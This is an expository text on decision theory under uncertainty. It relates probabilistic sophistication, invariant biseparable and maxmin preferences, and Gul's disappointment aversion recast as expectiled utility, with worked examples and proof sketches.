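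In finance, homogeneity has been controversial from the start. A bank that holds ten times as much of an asset may face more than ten times the risk, because it cannot sell that much quickly. Castagnoli and colleagues therefore require only that scaling up a position never reduce the risk per unit. In terms of preferences, if f ≿ x, then every mixture of f with x must also be at least as good as x. One can reconcile the bank's case with homogeneity by describing the outcomes more fully. If a forced sale brings a lower price, the larger position yields worse outcomes in some states and is not a scaled-up copy of the smaller one. This reply does not work for the election bettor, whose utilities are scaled exactly.

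Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Certainty Independence and the Separation of Utility and Beliefs*, defend the axiom on other grounds. They show that we can completely separate utility from the rest of the representation only if certainty independence holds, and call the condition "mild but not completely innocuous". Utility has no natural unit, so we are free to multiply the election bettor's u by 10. The prize of 100 then becomes 1,000, and the bettor's choices stay the same only if the penalty rises from 2 to 20. The penalty therefore depends partly on the bettor's utility scale. In the smooth example, moving the origin of u would likewise require a new transformation. If I is invariant and v = au + b with a > 0, then I(v(f)) = aI(u(f)) + b, so the same I, and in maxmin the same set of probabilities, works on every scale.

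For bets, biseparability already achieves this, because the weights ρ are the same on every scale. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Yang (2022), in *On the cardinal utility equivalence of biseparable preferences*, show that this uniqueness follows when utility is continuous and some event has a weight strictly between 0 and 1, so we need not assume it. Certainty independence extends the separation to acts with any number of outcomes. This separation gives an economist a good reason to want the axiom, for instance to compare two people's beliefs without first matching their utility scales. But it gives the election bettor no reason to treat a large prize like a small one.

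### Why multiplier preferences are not a counterexample here

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed multiplier preferences for someone who has a best guess Q about the probabilities but fears that it is wrong. They are variational preferences whose penalty is θR(P | Q), where θ > 0 measures trust in Q and the relative entropy R measures how far P is from Q. Castagnoli and colleagues give the formula in two equivalent forms:

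min over P of [EU_P(f) + θR(P | Q)] = −θ log [Q(E₁)e^(−u(x₁)/θ) + … + Q(Eₙ)e^(−u(xₙ)/θ)].

This appears to violate homogeneity. Suppose θ satisfies e^(−u/θ) = 2^(−u), the event E has Q(E) = ½, and the losing prize has utility 0. Raising the winning prize's utility from 2 to 4 then raises the value of a bet on E only from about 0.68 to about 0.91, whereas homogeneity would require the value to double.

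But the right side of the formula is an increasing function of the expected value, under Q, of v(x) = −e^(−u(x)/θ). Over Savage acts, this person therefore makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser with probability Q and utility v. Preference midpoints are derived from choices, so they are midpoints in v rather than u. For example, the midpoint of outcomes with u = 0 and u = 2 has u of about 0.68, not 1. With mixtures built from these midpoints, the person satisfies full independence, and therefore certainty independence.

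The violation appears only if something other than bets on states determines u. In the framework of Anscombe and Aumann, lotteries with known chances determine it. An even lottery between the outcomes with u = 0 and u = 2 has utility 1, while the bet on E is worth only 0.68, and the gap identifies θ. In this framework, which Strzalecki (2011) uses in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, multiplier preferences are exactly the variational preferences that can also be represented by the expected value of a transformed u. Savage's sure-thing principle distinguishes them from other variational preferences.

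For the election bettor, by contrast, every model with a finite penalty gives the coin an even chance, so we can measure u from bets on the coin and then the penalty from bets on the election. A multiplier penalty allows models that distort the chances of the coin as well as those of the election, so we cannot use any event among the states to measure u separately from θ.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Ghirardato and colleagues describe a person who squares the probabilities of both lotteries and events. This person violates Schmeidler's axioms for Choquet expected utility when the mixtures are lotteries but satisfies them when the mixtures are subjective. Whether someone satisfies certainty independence can thus depend on the type of mixture, so a claim that a model violates the axiom is incomplete unless it specifies the type.

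## What follows when both conditions hold

A person whose preferences are both probabilistically sophisticated and invariant biseparable has a probability P and a cardinal utility u, as in Savage's theory, but need not rank acts by expected utility.

### Only the distribution of utility matters

If f and g induce the same lottery under P, then P(f ≿ x) = P(g ≿ x) for every outcome x. Each act then stochastically dominates the other, so f ∼ g and I(u(f)) = I(u(g)).

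The same argument works for acts with no outcome in common. An act gives an outcome at least as good as x exactly when it gives a utility of at least u(x), so P(f ≿ x) depends only on the distribution of u(f). Two acts are therefore equally good whenever their utilities have the same distribution. Writers on finance call a functional with this property law-invariant.

Grant and Kajii (2005), in *Probabilistically Sophisticated Multiple Priors*, reach this conclusion from Grant's weaker definition of probabilistic sophistication, which does not require dominance. They choose one outcome to represent each utility level and substitute it into both acts. The two acts then induce the same lottery, while u(f) and u(g) are unchanged. This step requires I. In an example that Grant took from Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children. Her preferences have a probability but cannot be represented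 by any I, because both outcomes have the same utility and any I would make her indifferent among all arrangements.

Since ρ(E) is the value of getting utility 1 on E and 0 otherwise, it depends only on P(E). So ρ(E) = w(P(E)), where w rises strictly from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. Two people who meet both conditions and share the same u, P and w agree about every bet, but they may disagree about acts with three or more outcomes.

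### Neither condition implies the other

Every maxmin chooser has invariant biseparable preferences, including the Ellsberg chooser who values each bet by its lowest expected utility. But no single probability distribution is consistent with that chooser's bets on the urn.

A maxmin preference can also violate probabilistic sophistication when a probability fits all the bets. The person who consults three forecasts of a horse race gives each horse a weight of 0.2 and each pair 0.5, which fits a P that makes the horses equally likely. Yet this person can prefer one act to another when both pay 0 if C wins and both induce the same lottery under that P.

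| Forecast | 100 if A wins, 50 if B wins | 50 if A wins, 100 if B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Morning paper | 65 | 55 |
| Evening paper | 45 | 60 |
| Radio | 40 | 35 |

The person values the first act at 40 and the second at 35. No other P would help, since any P that fits the bets must make the horses equally likely.

For the converse, we need someone who ranks acts by their lotteries but has no invariant I on any utility scale. Suppose someone values every act that pays dollars at the lower of two numbers. The first is the act's average payoff, and the second is 10 dollars plus its value under the squared-chance rule with u(x) = x. Both numbers depend only on the lottery and rise when the lottery improves, so this person is probabilistically sophisticated. We call this person the threshold bettor, because their caution starts only when enough is at stake. Multiplier preferences would not work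 as an example, because they coincide with expected utility over Savage acts.

| Bet on a fair coin | Average | Squared-chance value plus 10 | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 or 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 or 0 | 50 | 35 | 35 |

For the threshold bettor, a coin bet is worth the average of its prizes if they are at most 40 dollars apart. The preference midpoint of 40 and 0 is then 20, because the bets "40 or 20" and "20 or 0" are worth 30 and 10, and a coin bet between those amounts is worth 20, the same as "40 or 0". Likewise, the midpoint of any two amounts up to 40 dollars apart is their average. If a biseparable formula fitted these preferences, u would have to be linear over the whole range and heads would have to have weight ½. The bet "100 or 0" would then be worth 50, but it is worth 35. So the preferences are not biseparable, and therefore not invariant biseparable.

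### Rank-dependent utility

The Allais chooser meets both conditions without maximising expected utility. The squared-chance rule belongs to a family called rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982 for lotteries with known chances. For an act with outcomes x₁ ≿ … ≿ xₙ on the events E₁, …, Eₙ, its value is

u(xₙ) + Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ⁻¹ [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₊₁)] w(P(E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eᵢ)).

This is the Choquet formula with ρ(E) = w(P(E)), so it has both invariances. It depends only on the lottery because P(E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eᵢ) is the probability of getting xᵢ or better.

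Suppose three states are equally likely and an act gives utilities of 0, 50 and 100 in them. With w(p) = p², the calculation is as follows.

| Step in utility | Chance of getting at least the higher level | Squared chance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 22.2 |
| 50 to 100 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 5.6 |

The act is worth 250/9, or about 27.8, while its expected utility is 50. It makes no difference which state gives which utility.

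Collecting the terms for each outcome gives weights of 5/9 on the worst outcome, 3/9 on the middle one and 1/9 on the best. These sum to 1, so they form a probability on the three states. Grant and Kajii use this to show that many rank-dependent preferences belong to the maxmin class. Whenever w is convex, the value of an act is its lowest expected utility over all probabilities Q with Q(E) ≥ w(P(E)) for every event E. In the example, Q must give each state at least 1/9 and each pair at least 4/9. The set of such Q contains all six ways of distributing 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 over the states, so some Q in it puts 5/9 on whichever state has the worst outcome. A set of probabilities can yield preferences that depend only on lotteries, provided the set is symmetric across equally likely events.

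Another member of the class, called ε-contamination, puts weight 1 − ε on an act's expected utility under P and weight ε on its worst utility. Its set consists of all mixtures (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q assigns probability 0 to every event that has probability 0 under P. A small ε can produce Allais's choices. Let the utilities of 0, 500 and 2,500 be 0, 0.9 and 1, and let ε = 0.01. Acts 1 to 4 then have values of 0.9, 0.892, 0.098 and 0.099, so the person chooses act 1 and act 4. The extra 1% weight on the worst outcome affects only the choice between acts 1 and 2, because acts 3 and 4 both have a worst utility of 0.

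This rule satisfies the definition of probabilistic sophistication but not the axioms of Machina and Schmeidler. Adding even a one-in-a-million chance of nothing to a sure 500 lowers its value from 0.9 to about 0.891, and that jump violates P6. Grant and Kajii also let the person ignore the best outcomes up to a total probability of γ. When γ > 0, the person may gain nothing from a better top prize, which violates strict dominance, so such preferences are probabilistically sophisticated only under the weaker definition.

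Each rule with two parameters ε and γ has a weighting function that is a straight line apart from a flat stretch at 0 and a possible jump at 1. These rules serve as building blocks because every convex w is the upper envelope of such functions. Grant and Kajii prove that, under their definition, a maxmin preference is probabilistically sophisticated exactly when it values every act by the lowest of a collection of rank-dependent values, all with the same u and P and with convex weighting functions. The collection may contain more than one weighting function, so the class is wider than rank-dependent utility. It includes expectiled utility, for example, which no single w can represent.

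### One agreed event

Marinacci (2002), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Multiple Priors*, found a condition that rules out all of these examples. If all the priors (the probabilities in a maxmin chooser's set D) give some event the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1, then a probabilistically sophisticated maxmin chooser maximises expected utility.

The result would be trivial if the priors agreed on every event, but agreement on a single event is enough. To see why, suppose every Q in D gives the event A the probability q.

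1. Take any event E with P(E) = P(A). Bets on E and on A induce the same lotteries, so the lowest probability of E over D is also q. The complements of E and A are equally likely too, so the lowest probability of "not E" is 1 − q, which means that the highest probability of E is q. Hence all the priors agree on E.
2. Take two small disjoint events F and F′ that are equally likely under P. Choose an event H, disjoint from both, such that F-or-H is as likely as A. By the first step, every Q in D gives both F-or-H and F′-or-H the probability q. So Q(F) = Q(F′).
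3. Cut S into n equally likely pieces. By the second step, every Q gives each piece a probability of 1/n. As n grows, this forces Q(G) = P(G) for every event G, so D contains only P.

Marinacci's theorem also covers α-maxmin, except when α = ½. Let m and M be the lowest and highest probabilities of E over D. The person gives E the weight αm + (1 − α)M, which must equal q. The complement of E gets the weight α(1 − M) + (1 − α)(1 − m), which must equal 1 − q. Adding these equations gives (2α − 1)(M − m) = 0, so M = m unless α = ½. When α = ½, the weights on an event and its complement add up to 1 whatever the priors are, so the first step fails.

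The result does not apply to the squared-chance rule because its priors agree only on events that P gives probability 0 or 1. If P(E) = p, the probabilities that the priors give E range from p² to 1 − (1 − p)², which is ¼ to ¾ for a fair coin. Under ε-contamination, the range always has width ε.

Marinacci considered the condition mild, since people usually know the chances of something. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, every possible composition gives red a chance of 1/3. Grant and Kajii reply that the condition is "not so innocuous" because it excludes ε-contamination, which economists use in applied work. Who is right depends on what the set D represents. If D lists the probabilities that a person thinks might be correct, someone who knows that a coin is fair should have priors that all give heads ½. But the Allais chooser may be just as sure that the coin is fair, and still have priors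 that give heads anywhere from ¼ to ¾. That chooser's D reflects caution rather than doubt about the coin, so knowing the chances does not justify Marinacci's condition.

We can test the condition without settling this. Strzalecki (2011), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences*, proves that a maxmin chooser's priors agree on a nontrivial event exactly when the independence axiom holds for bets on some such event. For maxmin, this means the weights on the event and its complement add to 1. The Allais chooser fails this test even for a coin toss, since heads and tails each have weight ¼.

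The theorem therefore limits what maxmin can describe. Suppose someone makes Ellsberg's choices with the urn and Allais's choices with a roulette wheel, values bets on red and black on the wheel by expected utility, and cares only about the chances when betting on the wheel. No set of priors can represent this person's preferences, because the theorem implies expected utility for acts that depend only on the wheel, and Allais's choices violate expected utility.

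### Variational and uncertainty-averse preferences

Strzalecki extends the result to variational preferences, which replace the set D with a penalty for each probability. A probabilistically sophisticated person with such preferences maximises expected utility if, for every finite level r, all probabilities with penalty exactly r agree on some event. The event may differ between levels. Strzalecki assumes that utility is unbounded and that only countably additive probabilities matter.

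The proof uses Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini's result that if a variational preference is probabilistically sophisticated with respect to P, the penalty for Q depends on how strongly Q distorts P and over how much of the state space, but not on which events it distorts. The set of probabilities at each penalty level is therefore symmetric across events that are equally likely under P, and much the same three steps show that each set contains only P.

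The threshold bettor, who has variational preferences, is an example of how a person can avoid the theorem's conclusion. P has penalty 0, the other priors of the squared-chance rule have penalties of at most 10, and everything else has an infinite penalty. For any event of probability p, some prior with penalty exactly 10 assigns it the lowest value, p², and another assigns it the highest, 1 − (1 − p)². The priors with penalty 10 agree on no event, so the theorem does not apply. As a result, the bettor's choices violate independence for coin bets with large enough stakes, though they satisfy it for small ones.

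Strzalecki also counts multiplier preferences as exceptions, because mixtures of outcomes determine u in his framework. Over Savage acts they are expected utility preferences, so they are not exceptions in the sense used here.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic sophistication, second order stochastic dominance, and uncertainty aversion*, consider the still wider class of uncertainty-averse preferences, which keep the taste for hedging but need not satisfy constant-additivity or homogeneity. As with penalties, the probabilistically sophisticated ones are those that treat two distortions of P alike if they differ only in which equally likely events they distort. The tension with expected utility remains whenever all the relevant probabilities agree on some nontrivial event. According to Strzalecki, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues first extract the part of the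 person's ranking that ambiguity does not affect, which is usually incomplete, and then look for such an event in it. Strzalecki's axiom identifies the event directly from the person's bets.

With known probabilities, a taste for hedging implies a dislike of spreads in utility, which links it to second-order stochastic dominance. One act second-order dominates another if it has at least as high an expected value for every increasing concave function of utility. In particular, an act dominates any other that has the same average utility but spreads it more widely. For example, an act might give utilities of 0, 50 and 100 in three equally likely states. Rotating the utilities across the states gives two more acts that a probabilistically sophisticated person finds just as good. An equal mixture of all three acts gives 50 in every state. Someone who likes hedging must find that mixture at least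 as good as the original act, so they weakly prefer 50 for sure to the spread.

### The collapse to the mean

Mathematicians who study insurance and finance have found the same tension. An insurer might want a pricing rule that depends only on the distribution of a claim and adds a safety margin to the expected loss. But if the rule is convex and even one uncertain payoff can be bought and sold at the same price in any quantity, the rule reduces to the expected value, with no margin. More generally, Bellini, Koch-Medina and colleagues (2020) show in *Law-invariant functionals that collapse to the mean* that, under mild continuity conditions, any convex, law-invariant functional that is linear along one nonconstant random variable with a nonzero mean must be an affine function of the mean.

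*A unifying perspective on the collapse to the mean for law-invariant functionals* (Liebrich, 2026) derives such results without assuming convexity. It instead requires the functional to respect the convex order, which for preferences means never preferring a more spread-out distribution of utility to a less spread-out one with the same mean.

For invariant biseparable preferences, the idea gives a short proof. Suppose a probabilistically sophisticated person never prefers a spread, and gives heads and tails on a fair coin a weight of ½ each. Then the profile that gives t on heads and −t on tails is worth 0 for every t, by the two invariances. Take any profile ψ with mean 0, and choose t so large that all the values of ψ lie between −t and t. Replacing each value of ψ with a gamble between t and −t that has the same mean turns ψ into the coin bet, so the coin bet is a spread of ψ and I(ψ)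 ≥ 0. But ψ is itself a spread of 0 for sure, so I(ψ) ≤ 0. Hence I(ψ) equals the mean of ψ, and constant-additivity extends this to every profile. Any nontrivial event whose weight and complement's weight add up to 1 would serve in place of the coin.

Homogeneity is essential here. The threshold bettor never prefers a spread and weights heads and tails ½ each in small bets, but values the coin bet below its average at higher stakes.

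The dislike of spreads is essential too. Consider a rank-dependent chooser with the weighting function w(p) = 3p² − 2p³, which rises strictly from 0 to 1. Since w(p) + w(1 − p) = 1 for every p, the weights on any event and its complement add up to 1. In particular, a fair coin has weights of ½ and ½, which fixes the utility scale. But a ¾ chance of utility 100, and 0 otherwise, is worth 84.4 to this person instead of 75. They meet both conditions and have an agreed weight of the kind that reduces maxmin to expected utility, yet they don't maximise expected utility. So probabilistic sophistication and invariant biseparability don't imply expected utility without a further assumption about hedging or spreads.

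### Separate rules for known and unknown chances

Another way to avoid the collapse is to apply different rules to known and unknown chances. Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, describe a person who evaluates uncertain acts by the worst of several priors and lotteries by the worst of several rank-dependent weighting functions. A single hedging axiom, covering both lotteries and acts, produces both kinds of caution.

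Stadje (2023) combines rank-dependent utility with the penalties of variational preferences. The states have no known probabilities, but in each state the person faces a lottery with known chances, which they value by a rank-dependent rule. They then take the lowest penalised expectation of these values over the possible probabilities of the states.

Suppose a person receives a prize of utility 100 only if a candidate wins an election and the person then wins an even-chance spin of a wheel. The person squares known chances, attaches no penalty to probabilities of victory between 0.3 and 0.7, and rules out all others. If the prize depended only on the wheel, it would be worth 25. If it depended only on the election, it would be worth 30, whether the bet was on the candidate winning or losing. With both, it is worth 0.3 × 25 = 7.5. This person can make Allais's choices with the wheel and Ellsberg's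 choices with the election, even though all the priors give the wheel the same chances.

The theory achieves this by taking the wheel's chances as given. The observer must know which uncertainties have known chances before applying either rule, whereas Savage derived every probability from choices between acts.

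## Disappointment aversion over general outcomes

Probabilistic sophistication and invariant biseparability do not determine how a person values an act with three or more outcomes. Adding an axiom about when hedging helps determines this up to a single parameter β. Gul (1991) proposed the resulting theory for lotteries over money in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, to account for the Allais paradox with one more parameter than expected utility.

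### Gul's equation

In Gul's theory, the person compares each outcome of a lottery with the value of the lottery itself. Outcomes worth less than the lottery are disappointing, and the others are elating. Given a utility u and a number β > −1, the value of the lottery is the v that solves

v = E[k_v(x)],

where k_v(x) = u(x) if u(x) < v, and k_v(x) = (u(x) + βv)/(1 + β) if u(x) ≥ v.

When β is positive, the person is disappointment averse, because disappointing outcomes count in full while elating ones count as if they were closer to v. When β = 0, the equation reduces to expected utility. When β is negative, elating outcomes count for more than their utility, and the person seeks elation.

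Suppose that in Allais's example 0, 500 and 2,500 have utilities of 0, 0.85 and 1. Act 2 then has an expected utility of 0.8565, compared with 0.85 for the sure 500 of act 1. With β = 1, the value of act 2 falls to about 0.848, because the 1% chance of getting nothing is a disappointment and receives extra weight. Acts 3 and 4 are worth about 0.049 and 0.053, so the person chooses acts 1 and 4, as many people do.

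In *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (current version November 2026), Fabio Bellini, Fabio Maccheroni and three co-authors name three limits of Gul's formulation. It covers only money, although a novelist whose manuscript is rejected after years of hope is as clear a case of disappointment as a gambler who loses. None of its axioms is about disappointment, so the interpretation rests on the formula. Its value v is also implicit, because v appears on both sides of the equation. In *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020) argue that an implicit value makes it hard to solve for a person's best choice and is not a plausible description of how anyone decides.

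### Elation against disappointment

Subtracting v from both sides of Gul's equation makes it easier to read. For an elating outcome, k_v(x) − v is (u(x) − v)/(1 + β). For a disappointing one, it is −(v − u(x)). The average of these differences must be zero, so v solves Gul's equation exactly when

E[(u(f) − v)⁺] = (1 + β) E[(v − u(f))⁺],

where t⁺ is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The left side is expected elation, and the expectation on the right is expected disappointment. At the person's value for f, expected elation is 1 + β times expected disappointment.

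As v rises from the utility of the worst outcome to that of the best, expected elation falls to zero and expected disappointment rises from zero, so the equation has exactly one solution. Outcomes enter the equation only through their utilities, so they can be of any kind. We can therefore apply the equation to an act f over any set of states with a probability measure P.

In one of the paper's examples, a person must commit to a sport before knowing how busy the coming week will be. Running is tolerable even in a busy week. Rock climbing is thrilling in a light week and mostly frustrating in a busy one, and strength training lies in between. Suppose the three kinds of week are equally likely and the utilities are as shown in the table. The last three columns give the value of each sport for three values of β.

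| Sport | Light week | Ordinary week | Busy week | β = 1 | β = 0 | β = −½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 60 | 50 | 40 | 47.5 | 50 | 52.5 |
| Strength training | 80 | 55 | 25 | 46.25 | 53.3 | 60 |
| Rock climbing | 100 | 50 | 0 | 37.5 | 50 | 62.5 |

The disappointment-averse person runs, the expected-utility maximiser lifts weights and the elation seeker climbs. If the value v of climbing is below 50, only the busy week disappoints, and the balance requires (100 − v) + (50 − v) = 2v, which gives v = 37.5. Gul's equation gives the same number. At v = 37.5, the ordinary week counts as (50 + 37.5)/2 = 43.75 and the light week as (100 + 37.5)/2 = 68.75, and the average of 0, 43.75 and 68.75 is 37.5.

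Statisticians call this v an expectile. An expectile is the number that best fits a random quantity when squared errors on one side count more than squared errors on the other, and Whitney Newey and James Powell studied such numbers in 1987. Here v minimises the average of (u(f) − v)², with the squares multiplied by 1 + β in states where u(f) falls short of v. Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance equation again. The paper calls the expectile of a person's utility their expectiled utility.

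Expectiled utility meets both of the conditions discussed so far. Only the distribution of utility enters the balance, and a stochastically better distribution raises v. Adding a constant to every utility raises v by that constant, and multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies v by it too. For a bet xEy with x ≻ y, the balance gives the better prize the weight

ρ(E) = P(E) / (1 + β(1 − P(E))).

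With β = 1, an event of probability 1/3 has weight 0.2, and an event of probability 2/3 has weight 0.5. The two people in the earlier horse race example, who valued the three-outcome race act at 40 and 35, have the same weights. A disappointment-averse person with β = 1 who thinks the horses equally likely therefore agrees with both of them about every bet on the race, but values the race act at 37.5. The value 37.5 confirms that expectiled utility is not rank-dependent, since the rank-dependent formula with these weights gives 35.

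### An adversary who distorts the odds

For β ≥ 0, expectiled utility is a case of maxmin expected utility. For each event E, let Q_E be the probability obtained by multiplying the odds of E by 1 + β while leaving probabilities conditional on E and on its complement unchanged. The paper's Theorem 3 states that the person's value for f is the lowest expected utility of f under any Q_E, and that this minimum is reached when E is the set of disappointing states.

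With β = 1, Nature has these ways of spoiling the climber's week.

| Nature doubles the odds of | Light | Ordinary | Busy | Expected utility of climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50 |
| a busy week | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 37.5 |
| a busy or ordinary week | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 40 |
| a busy or light week | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 50 |

The other events are no better for Nature, so climbing is worth 37.5, as before.

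The general proof takes two steps. Under Q_E, the expected value of u(f) − v is a positive multiple of

E[u(f) − v] + β E[(u(f) − v) 1_E],

where 1_E is 1 on E and 0 elsewhere, and the expectations use P. The second term is lowest when E contains the states in which u(f) is below v and no states in which it is above. For that E, the sum equals E[(u(f) − v)⁺] − (1 + β) E[(v − u(f))⁺], which is zero by the balance equation. So no Q_E gives f an expected utility below v, and one of them gives exactly v.

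By the paper's Theorem 9, the lowest expected utility stays the same if Nature can choose from the larger set of all probabilities Q that never scale up one state's probability by more than 1 + β times as much as another's. Larry Wasserman and Joseph Kadane studied such sets in 1992 as a way of making statistical conclusions robust to errors in the assumed probabilities. In the example, Nature could choose 0.25, 0.3 and 0.45 for a light, ordinary and busy week, which would make climbing worth 40, but it can make climbing worth even less by picking one event and doubling its odds.

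Marinacci's theorem does not turn these preferences into expected utility because, for β > 0, the probabilities in the set disagree about every event whose probability under P is strictly between 0 and 1. With β = 1, for example, the probability of heads for a fair coin ranges from 1/3 to 2/3 across the set. As with the Allais chooser, this range reflects caution rather than doubt about the coin, and β determines the size of the set.

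Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues had already removed the implicit value in another way, for lotteries over money. They hold the probabilities fixed and vary the utility function. For each reference level r, used in place of v, they find the expected value of k_r and convert it back into a sure outcome. For β > 0, the value of the lottery is the lowest result over all r. For climbing, with results measured in utility, r = 25 and r = 50 both give about 41.7, and the minimum of 37.5 comes at r = 37.5. This form helps solve decision problems. When the options form a convex and compact set, a disappointment-averse person's best choice is also the best choice of some more risk-averse expected-utility maximiser, whose problem is usually easier to solve. For example, a disappointment-averse investor puts less into a risky asset than an expected-utility investor with the same u.

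### Disappointment hedging

These formulas describe disappointment aversion, but we still need an axiom that expresses it in terms of choices. A state is disappointing for f if f(s) ≺ f, meaning that the person would rather have f than the sure outcome f(s). The axiom of disappointment hedging requires that

f ∼ g ⇒ ½h ⊕ ½f ≾ ½h ⊕ ½g

for every simple act h that has the same disappointing states as f. Here ⊕ is the subjective mixture built from preference midpoints. If h and f let the person down in the same states, mixing them gives no protection. Since g is as good as f, and may do well when h does badly, mixing h with g should be at least as good.

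Suppose the climber could also go surfing, which is best in an ordinary week but impossible in a busy one, or take a lunch-hour class at work, which is best in a busy week. The values are for β = 1.

| Act | Light | Ordinary | Busy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, climbing | 100 | 50 | 0 | 37.5 |
| h, surfing | 50 | 100 | 0 | 37.5 |
| g, lunch-hour class | 0 | 50 | 100 | 37.5 |
| ½h ⊕ ½f | 75 | 75 | 0 | 37.5 |
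| ½h ⊕ ½g | 25 | 75 | 50 | 43.75 |

Climbing, surfing and the class all have the same distribution of utility. From the three lotteries alone, we could not tell that surfing and climbing disappoint in the same states while surfing and the class do not, or that the two mixtures differ, since they combine outcomes state by state. We therefore cannot state disappointment hedging as an axiom about lotteries alone. Tossing a coin to decide which of two lotteries to play does mix them, but the person then gets only one of the two outcomes, so neither can offset the other. Theorists therefore had to reformulate Gul's theory in terms of acts before they could state the axiom.

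Setting h = f turns disappointment hedging into ambiguity hedging, the axiom that singles out maxmin preferences among the invariant biseparable ones. Ambiguity hedging does not imply disappointment hedging, as the Allais chooser with squared chances shows. This chooser likes hedging and values climbing and surfing equally, at about 27.8. They value an equal mixture of the two at about 33.3, but mixing surfing with itself leaves its value at 27.8, which contradicts disappointment hedging with g = h. The squared-chance chooser values a smoother distribution even when the smoothing happens entirely among the good weeks, whereas the disappointment-averse person is indifferent to moving utility from the light week to the ordinary one as long as both remain elating.

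That indifference is the most demanding part of the axiom. Someone could reasonably dislike the gap between 100 and 50 for its own sake, even though neither outcome is a disappointment. Under the axiom, all aversion to spreads in utility comes from the fear of falling below the value of the act.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 4, the paper's main result, shows that a preference over simple acts satisfies probabilistic sophistication, invariant biseparability and disappointment hedging exactly when the person ranks acts by expectiled utility, for some continuous, nonconstant utility u and some β ≥ 0. The utility is cardinally unique, and β is unique. Reversing the preference in the disappointment hedging axiom gives an axiom called elation speculating, and the same theorem then holds with −1 < β ≤ 0. The outcomes must form a connected and separable metric space, where separable means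 that some countable list of outcomes comes arbitrarily close to every outcome. The states must either have a nonatomic P or consist of finitely many equally likely cells, with at least two cells, so the climber's three kinds of week qualify.

One direction follows from the formulas above. If f and h have the same disappointing states, adding their balance equations shows that the value of an equal mixture is the average of their values. The value of an equal mixture of g and h is at least the average of theirs, because the worst probability for the mixture gives each of them at least the value it has under its own worst probability.

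The other direction is harder. We start from the functional I on utility profiles that invariant biseparability provides.

1. Since disappointment hedging implies ambiguity hedging, I(φ + ψ) ≥ I(φ) + I(ψ) for all profiles, as in the proof for maxmin. Now suppose φ and χ fall below their own values in the same states. Comparing φ with the constant I(φ), which is equally good, the axiom gives I(χ + φ) ≤ I(χ + I(φ)) = I(χ) + I(φ). The two inequalities together mean that I is additive for profiles that disappoint in the same states.

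2. Let the states be finite in number and equally likely. By constant-additivity, it is enough to find out which profiles are worth 0. Take one, φ, and let A be the set of states where φ is at least 0. Add a large number η to φ on A, and subtract η elsewhere. We can split the resulting profile in two ways, and with η large enough every piece disappoints exactly outside A. One way separates φ from the added η. The other separates what happens on A from what happens outside it. Additivity applies to both splits. It also makes the value of each of the latter two pieces a weighted sum of utilities. When we compare the two splits, the terms in η cancel. What remains is that the weighted sum of φ over A equals the weighted sum of −φ over the other states, with positive weights that depend only on A.

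3. Exchanging the utilities in two states of A does not change the lottery. By probabilistic sophistication it does not change the value either, so all states in A have the same weight. The same holds for the states outside A. Expected elation is therefore a fixed multiple of expected disappointment, and the multiple can depend only on how many states A contains.

4. To show that it does not depend even on that, let the utility in one state sink from 0 to slightly below 0, and adjust the others so that the profile stays worth 0. The state has moved from the elating side to the disappointing side, but it contributes almost nothing to either. Since I is continuous, the multiples before and after must be equal. Calling the common multiple 1 + β gives the balance equation, and hedging implies β ≥ 0.

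5. If P is nonatomic, cut S into 2, 4, 8 and so on equally likely events. Each partition yields a β, and it is the same β each time because a bet on half of S belongs to all of them. Any other simple act lies between two acts built on a fine partition, one slightly worse and one slightly better, up to a rearrangement that leaves its lottery unchanged. Dominance then forces its value to be the expectile.

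Probabilistic sophistication is used in the third step, where it makes the weights uniform. Bellini and colleagues studied the case without it, in a setting where outcomes are lotteries. There, a dislike of simultaneous disappointments leads to evaluations that involve two probabilities, both derived from preferences. If the two probabilities coincide, the evaluation is an ordinary expectile.

### Finding β from one bet

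To measure β, choose outcomes x ≻ y and find a preference midpoint m of the two. Then look for an event F such that m ∼ xFy. The midpoint has a utility halfway between those of x and y, so F must have a weight of ½, which means that

½ = P(F) / (1 + β(1 − P(F))), and hence β = (2P(F) − 1) / (1 − P(F)).

If the bet is as good as the midpoint when F has probability 2/3, β is 1. A probability of 1/2 indicates expected utility, and one below 1/2 indicates elation seeking. When P is nonatomic, there is always an event F that makes the bet as good as the midpoint.

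A laboratory can do this with three coin bets and one further bet. The coin bets are those of the shortcut described earlier, which starts from x ≻ y and yields an outcome z that is the midpoint of two others, z₊ and z₋. With β = 1, heads has a weight of 1/3, so if x and y have utilities of 100 and 0, then z, z₊ and z₋ have utilities of about 33.3, 55.6 and 11.1. The last step is to find the event F for which z ∼ z₊Fz₋, which in this example has a probability of 2/3.

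Once β is known, other bets determine utilities. If u(x) = 1 and u(y) = 0, and z ∼ xEy, then u(z) = P(E)/(1 + β(1 − P(E))). Earlier methods found u before β. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt (2007), in *Eliciting Gul’s Theory of Disappointment Aversion by the Tradeoff Method*, suggested that economists had made little practical use of Gul's theory partly because no procedure for measuring its parameters existed. They supplied one that finds u from sequences of equal tradeoffs. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also find u first. They keep only the preferences between two lotteries that still hold whenever both are mixed with the same third lottery, and u represents this part of the ranking.

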